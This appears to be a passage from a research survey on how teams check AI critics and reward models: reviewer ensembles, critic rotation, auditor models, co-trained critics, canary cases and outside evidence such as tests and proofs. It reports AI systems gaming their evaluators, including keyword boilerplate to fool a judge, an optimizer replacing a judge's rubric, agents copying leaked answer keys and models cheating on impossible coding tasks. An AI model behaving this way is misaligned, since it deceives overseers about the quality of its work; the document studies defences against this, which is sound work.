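Requiring every reviewer to approve a patch is much less useful when their errors have shared causes, but most of the drawback remains. With independent reviewers, this rule accepts 1/28 as many wrong patches as majority voting. With shared causes, it accepts only about a third fewer and still rejects nearly a quarter of correct patches. If half of the patches are wrong, the rule is worth using only when a false acceptance does at least 13 times as much harm as a false rejection, compared with 9 times for independent reviewers. It also lets a single broken critic block everything, as happened in the proof system that treated crashes as rejections.

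Another option is to give more weight to critics that agree with the rest of the panel. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) added three deliberately broken judges to a panel of four. The correlation between the panel's plain average and reference scores fell from 0.24 to 0.13, but weighting by agreement brought it back to 0.23. The method also worked when six judges scored at random. But when five bad judges shared the same error, they outnumbered the four good ones and received all the weight, which reversed the panel's ranking.

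Apartsin and Aperstein rely on different vendors to prevent such a coalition, but Kohli's results make that a weak guarantee. In Kohli's tests, weighting and other standard ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

### One model auditing another

A second critic can also read the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues added, such as a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a particular wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, then a model from another family reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer.

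Models that resisted the cues on their own were not always good auditors. When the cue was an expert's endorsement, Kimi-K2.5 scored 82% alone and Qwen scored 66.5%, but Kimi scored only 50% when it audited Qwen's reasoning, which was worse than either model alone. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four kinds of cue. On the fourth, in which the user stated a preferred answer, it scored 64%, slightly below Qwen without an auditor, while GLM-5 scored 89%.

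Choosing the auditor by the kind of cue in each question gave 88.4% accuracy overall, compared with 82.4% for the best fixed auditor and 80.5% for no audit. This required knowing which cue each question contained, information a deployed system often won't have. More generally, a critic's score on its own may not carry over to a pipeline, so it is better to test critics in the combination and order in which the pipeline will use them.

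### Ensembles as a training reward

In training, the generator has many chances to find whatever the whole panel overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment with five reward models. All five learned from the same data, with different random seeds. The study compared three ways of combining their scores:

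- the mean,
- the lowest score, and
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

If four reviewers give a patch 4 and the fifth gives it 9, the mean is 5, the lowest score is 4, and the penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 3. But if all five mistakenly give it 9, all three methods return 9.

With best-of-*N* selection from up to 12,500 candidates, using the lowest score or the penalty prevented any decline in the gold score. Using the mean did not prevent a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

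These results show that an ensemble can remove errors that come from chance differences in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits still worked because every member made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a growing ensemble with a shared bias steers the generator toward whatever scores well on the biased average.

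More recent experiments have found that using several critics helps, but only to a degree. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to math problems, averaging their scores gave slightly better choices than using one model and made the winning score less inflated. More elaborate methods did not clearly beat the plain average, though the generator solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for differences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising. The generator seemed to have found answers that evaluators in general scored too highly.

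### When rotation helps

Rotation uses only one critic at a time, so it takes about as much compute as a single critic. An exploit then works only when the critic in use has the weakness it relies on.

Suppose the coding agent can either make an honest attempt to fix a bug or add the comment claiming that another module handles permissions. Each bug goes to a randomly chosen reviewer. A share *s* of the reviewers always accept the comment, and the rest accept it at their usual rate for wrong patches, *f*. On average, the reviewers approve the comment at a rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)·*f* and honest attempts at a rate of *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*. The comment therefore earns more approval when

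*s* > *p*·(*t* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.89*p*. For the comment to be worthwhile, more than 53% of reviewers must have the weakness on bugs that the agent gets right 60% of the time, but 9% is enough on bugs that it gets right only 10% of the time.

The next table uses the same training rule as the earlier fixed-reviewer example, again starting with the comment in 1% of attempts. It shows how many rounds pass before half of the attempts include the comment.

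| Reviewers with the weakness | Easier bugs (*p* = 0.6) | Harder bugs (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Never, the comment dies out | 6 |
| 2 of 3 | 24 | 3 |
| All | 8 | 3 |

Rotation removes the exploit only when most reviewers reject it and the agent has a reasonable chance of succeeding honestly. If two of the three reviewers share the weakness, rotation only delays the exploit's takeover on easier bugs from round 8 to round 24. If all three share it, rotation has no effect. On harder bugs, rotation doesn't remove the exploit even when only one reviewer is flawed, because honest work gets so little approval. That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurred only on hard problems.

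Averaging the three reviewers' verdicts would give the comment the same average reward as rotation, with less noise but three times as many reviews. Requiring all three to approve would protect the easier bugs even if two reviewers had the weakness, because the comment would pass 10% of the time and honest attempts 44%.

How long each reviewer is used also matters. If a flawed reviewer is used alone for 20 rounds on the easier bugs, nearly every attempt will use the comment by the end. In this simple model, a sound reviewer would reverse that within a few rounds. Real generators may recover less easily, because they can stop producing the honest alternatives that the next critic would need to reward. Waiting for signs of exploitation before switching isn't clearly the right rule either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the reward was often still useful when exploitation began, since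 in 33 of 42 runs the generator's training answers had not yet reached their most accurate stretch.

Rotation can also expose an exploit without any labels. If one reviewer approves far more of the same agent's patches than the others do, the team can check that reviewer's approvals for an exploit. This comparison won't reveal a weakness that all the reviewers share.

### The nearest test of rotation

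Few studies, if any, seem to have directly compared a generator trained against a changing set of critics with one trained against a fixed set. In the closest experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) changed the criteria but kept the same judge. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria from the reward, using the same remaining criteria for all the answers they were comparing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the models on separate benchmarks.

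On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude had fallen by step 600 to 21.5 points below its peak without dropout, 18.0 points below with 30% dropout and 16.4 points below with 50%. The peaks were about the same, so dropout mostly slowed the later decline. In medicine, 50% dropout raised the average late score by only 2 points, and removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Each condition was run only once.

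The decline may have continued because random dropout, before GRPO rescales the rewards, shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same proportion. An exploit that is rewarded under the full rubric is therefore still rewarded on average. Dropout does make the reward for relying on a single criterion erratic, which Yang and colleagues think slows learning of such shortcuts. But the judge stays the same throughout, so the model being trained can still exploit its misreadings.

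Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them separately. If three criteria all ask for a well-organized answer, dropping each independently half the time removes all three in only 12.5% of cases, while dropping them as a group removes them in 50%. This suggests that a team rotating critics should treat those with the same weakness as one critic, because swapping between them rewards the exploit almost as often as before.

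### Retraining the critic as the generator changes

A team can keep training one critic on the generator's latest outputs instead of switching between existing critics. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues described earlier, each round added preference labels for 1,000 instructions. Strong optimization against the first reward model drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances from the starting model.

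Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the reward models from earlier rounds as a panel. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone, and neither matched a single model trained on all the labels collected so far. With reward models about twice as large, the panel came close to matching it. New labels mattered more than keeping old critics in these experiments, but the models were small (the generator had 410 million parameters), and the results may differ at larger scales.

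*RLAC* (2025) updates the critic more continuously. For each output, the critic names one specific thing that is likely to be wrong, such as a false claim or a test the code will fail, and an outside validator checks it. The critic earns the reward if the fault is real, and the generator earns it if not. The critic therefore gains nothing by approving everything or inventing faults.

The study compared this critic with a static one that did not learn. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, the generator reached 93.3% with the co-trained critic and 92.1% with the static critic, up from 91.5%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between the two critics is about two problems, and the critics' own results are more informative. Over three rounds, the share of the static critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%.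 The static critic had begun to repeat minor variations of earlier tests, and the generator had learned to avoid them.

On short biographies, a team that tracked only the percentage of correct facts would have chosen the wrong critic. The generator's facts were 82.5% correct with the static critic and 81.7% correct with the co-trained critic, but the generator with the static critic reached its figure by giving fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the generator with the co-trained critic gave 21.6.

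Co-training worked only because the validator's answers were informative. When random answers replaced the validator's in the biography task, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. The self-labelled refreshes described earlier have a similar weakness.

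## Checking the critic against evidence from outside the loop

If the team doubts its reviewer, it might add an auditor model that can overturn the reviewer's approvals. A bad patch then reaches users when the auditor wrongly lets it through. The auditor may be more accurate than the reviewer, and a panel of auditors may be more accurate still, but the pipeline still depends on a model's final verdict, with no later step to correct it.

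To stop relying on the critic, the team needs a result that doesn't depend on any model's judgment of the patch. Several kinds of evidence qualify, but each covers only some aspects of correctness.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Whether the patch passes these tests | Behavior that no test covers |
| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement |
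| Rule-based check | Whether a listed fault is present | Faults that nobody listed |
| Real outcome | Whether the patch caused trouble in use | Faults that haven't surfaced, and every rejected patch |
| Expert label | Whether an expert finds the work correct | The expert's mistakes, and work nobody had time to read |

### What a formal proof leaves to judgment

Formal proof is the strictest of these. But *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the proof-checking language Lean checks only the proof, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. A translation can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or substitute an easier claim. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore treats a Lean result as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original step.

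Automating that comparison makes the pipeline depend on a critic again. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs, a reviewer agent compares each theorem with its Lean version before the main proving work begins. If the reviewer approves a wrong translation, Lean may certify a proof of the wrong theorem.

AI self-review can miss the same error repeatedly. While building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, the *AI4SLT* (2026) project found three false statements that had survived several rounds of it. A person exposed them by constructing counterexamples. The agent had kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites instead of identifying the statements as false. Errors are harder to detect when a statement is true but weaker than intended, because its proof succeeds and leaves no gap as a clue.

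### An optimizer that drifted toward its judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running self-improving agents, mostly on contract and compliance review. An optimizer model rewrites an agent's prompt, the agent runs on a set of test cases, and the system keeps the new prompt if the score improves. For much of the work, a judge model supplies the score. The loop can overoptimize for that score even though no model's weights change.

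In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and overweighted certain keywords. The optimizer's instructions made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

Improving the judge's instructions was not an easy way out. On a code-quality task, four rounds of rewriting them left exact agreement with reference ratings slightly lower, at 43% instead of 46%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 52%. (People had rated only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to match them had rated the rest.)

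Wahi therefore made the auditor model's verdict advisory. The auditor still reads each proposed change to the prompt, but other safeguards can overrule its approval.

Deterministic checks come first. An ordinary program confirms that the system can still parse the prompt and that the required output format hasn't changed, and it searches the new text for instructions to read files or run commands. These checks guard against failures like an early incident in which an optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder prompt.

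The same program normally limits each change to at most two edits to the instructions and one new example. Without a limit, the optimizer could gradually memorize the test cases by adding one narrow rule after another. The limit slows this down, but it applies equally to useful rules and memorized ones.

After applying a change, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. It also keeps a frozen holdout set, chosen once at the start, that the optimizer and auditor never see. The system reports only the overall pass rate on these cases. On the largest suite, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

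A holdout set also can't reveal drift toward what the judge rewards if the same judge scores the holdout, because the favored keywords would earn credit on unseen cases just as they did on the training cases. To catch this drift, a team needs a score that doesn't come from the judge, such as a direct comparison with human reviewers' decisions on whether each clause breaks the rules.

The last safeguard is the canary case, a test that an agent can pass only by cheating. The idea came from one of 47 contract cases, where the answer key wrongly required the agent to flag a single period as a serious violation. Some agents passed that case because they had found cached answer keys on the computer and copied them. Those runs scored 100%, while the same agent without file access scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit for leaked answers before anyone trusts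 the result.

It is safer to trigger the audit whenever an agent passes the canary, whatever its total score. An agent that copies 46 answers and garbles one would score 98% and avoid an alarm set at 100%. An agent could also fail the canary deliberately, although Wahi has not seen this happen. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same idea to coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly. Frontier models often cheated on them, and stronger models generally cheated more.

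Over about fifty rounds of optimization, the safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases, the auditor had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others were avoidable rejections, because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. Wahi used one model family and ran no matched comparison without the safeguards, so the account is better evidence of how they work than of how much they help.

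### Written rules against a model reviewer

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares rule-based checks with a language model. The researchers planted 27 defects, such as duplicated references and patient counts that don't add up, in AI-written medical manuscripts and related files. The rule-based checks detected all 27 and raised none of the same alarms on the clean versions. A language model with a general instruction to find problems caught 11.

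The team had written the rules for these kinds of defect, so the perfect score shows that the programs work as designed but doesn't show how many natural errors they would catch. The comparison also favored the rules because the model read the manuscript text, while five defects were in analysis scripts and two were in the reference file. Of the 27 defects, 14 concerned writing style or code quality, and the model caught only 2 of those. It caught 9 of the other 13.

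The test ran offline, so it left out two of the most useful checks, which look up whether a cited paper exists and whether the citation names the right authors. A model can't answer either question just by reading the text.

Rules can also be wrong in ways their writers didn't foresee. One program wrongly reported that a study had failed to adjust for an important variable, because it was written for a results table with a different layout. Such a mistake is easier to trace than a model's, since anyone can read the rule and rerun it.

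### A verifier for the verifier

In DeepSeekMath-V2, a second verifier checks whether the first one's criticisms are real. Shao and colleagues trained the first verifier to predict the scores (0, 0.5 or 1) that experts gave to proofs. On a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Experts therefore rated a set of its analyses, and the team trained the second verifier, called a "meta-verifier", to predict those ratings. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented faults earned little.

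The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had just been trained to raise those ratings, so part of the increase could be overoptimization.

The meta-verifier also checks only the faults that the verifier reports. When the system labels new proofs automatically, the verifier analyzes each proof several times, and the meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets their score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets full marks. The meta-verifier therefore protects against false rejections, but an error that the verifier misses in every analysis still produces a false acceptance.

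Human experts provide the only check on the meta-verifier. They rated the analyses it learned from, compared some of the automatic labels with their own judgments, and graded the final competition proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with the experts but don't say how often. The rate of agreement matters because the last rounds of training relied on those labels alone.

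### Letting the critic reject but not certify

Experts can't read everything, so a team has to decide where their time is most useful. Sampling, seeded defects and sparse anchors all use that time to measure or correct a critic. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the critic to decide what experts read. The system discards any solution the critic rejects, and an expert has to confirm the ones it approves.

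Experts can then correct false acceptances but never see false rejections. The method therefore fixes a limit on false rejections, such as 5%, and looks for the critic with the lowest *f* within that limit. In the symbols used earlier,

expert reviews per correct solution found = 1 + (1 − *p*)·*f* / (*p*·*t*)

If 10% of solutions are correct, experts without a critic read 10 solutions for each correct one. A critic that accepts 95% of correct solutions (*t* = 0.95) and 42% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.42) cuts that to about 5.

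To lower *f*, Nie and colleagues split the critic's job in two. A model searches for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller pieces of it. A validator then judges separately whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if any one error gets enough "serious" votes out of the validator's 16. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rejected with false rejections limited to 5%.

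| Math problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | Separate search and validation | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested on. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. The untrained system then rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones.

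The method assumes that the team has known correct solutions resembling the new ones. That assumption may not hold even in the Putnam test, where the correct solutions were official ones and the wrong ones came from models. Correct proofs written by a model might differ enough from the official ones to raise the false rejection rate.

With stronger models, the system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. This is good evidence that its objections can be worth an expert's time, though it doesn't show how many errors it missed.

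### Stopping rules for a generator that adapts

Sometimes no expert will be available when the loop runs, but the team can label some complete runs in advance. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses such labeled runs to set the standard for accepting an output. The method aims to keep the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong below a chosen limit, however the generator adapts to the critic during a run.

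Suppose the agent has reached round 8. The method compares the critic's latest scores with those given to *N* wrong patches at round 8 of earlier runs. For each patch, it estimates *L*, how much more typical the scores are of correct patches than of wrong ones, and calculates

*E* = (*N* + 1)·*L*_new / (*L*_new + sum of *L* for the *N* wrong patches)

If the new patch is wrong, it is one more patch of the same kind, so *E* averages at most 1. The chance that *E* reaches 500 is then at most 1 in 500. Over 50 rounds, accepting a patch only when *E* is at least 500 keeps the chance of accepting any wrong patch at or below 10%. Using patches from the same round matters because a high score may mean less in later rounds.

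A threshold of 500 is so strict that 100 earlier runs could never justify accepting a patch, because *E* can't exceed *N* + 1. Hegazy and colleagues use a second batch of labeled runs to find how far they can relax the threshold while staying within the limit. In a simulation where the critic became steadily more misleading, the rate of wrong acceptances was 8.2% under a 10% limit.

The guarantee applies only if the labeled runs and the new run come from the same distribution, so a team that changes its agent, critic or mix of tasks may need new labels. The limit applies to the average error rate over all runs, including runs that accept nothing, which count as having no errors. If half of the runs accept nothing and the others each return one patch, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of the returned patches to be wrong.

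The labels also determine which outputs count as wrong. In a protein-design test, Hegazy and colleagues used a fast structure predictor as the critic and the slower AlphaFold 3 as the ground truth. AlphaFold 3 is itself a model, so the limit applies to designs that AlphaFold 3 would reject rather than to proteins that would fail in a laboratory.

### Where outside evidence runs out

Tests can be incomplete, as with the Django patches that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but were wrong by a stricter standard. Human labels can also be corrupted before they reach the system. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a data-processing error marked a contract as acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost points for it, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Mistakes in outside evidence do more harm when that evidence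 overrides the critic, so when the critic and the labels disagree, both should be checked.

Real outcomes may arrive too late. If the agent merges 200 patches a week and a missing permission check typically takes six weeks to cause an incident, the agent will have merged about 1,200 more patches by then. The agent or reviewer may also have changed, in which case the incident reflects an older version of the pipeline.

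Some tasks have no independent answer. In Wahi's free-form contract work, an output counts as correct if a judge model agrees that it meets a written requirement. Wahi acknowledges that using model-made ratings for most of the code-quality benchmark repeats the arrangement the work argues against, but the alternative was no benchmark. A team in this position can still use a program to check the parts it can, such as whether a cited clause exists, and have several people rate a sample of the rest. Where those people disagree, *t* and *f* depend on whose ratings the team uses.
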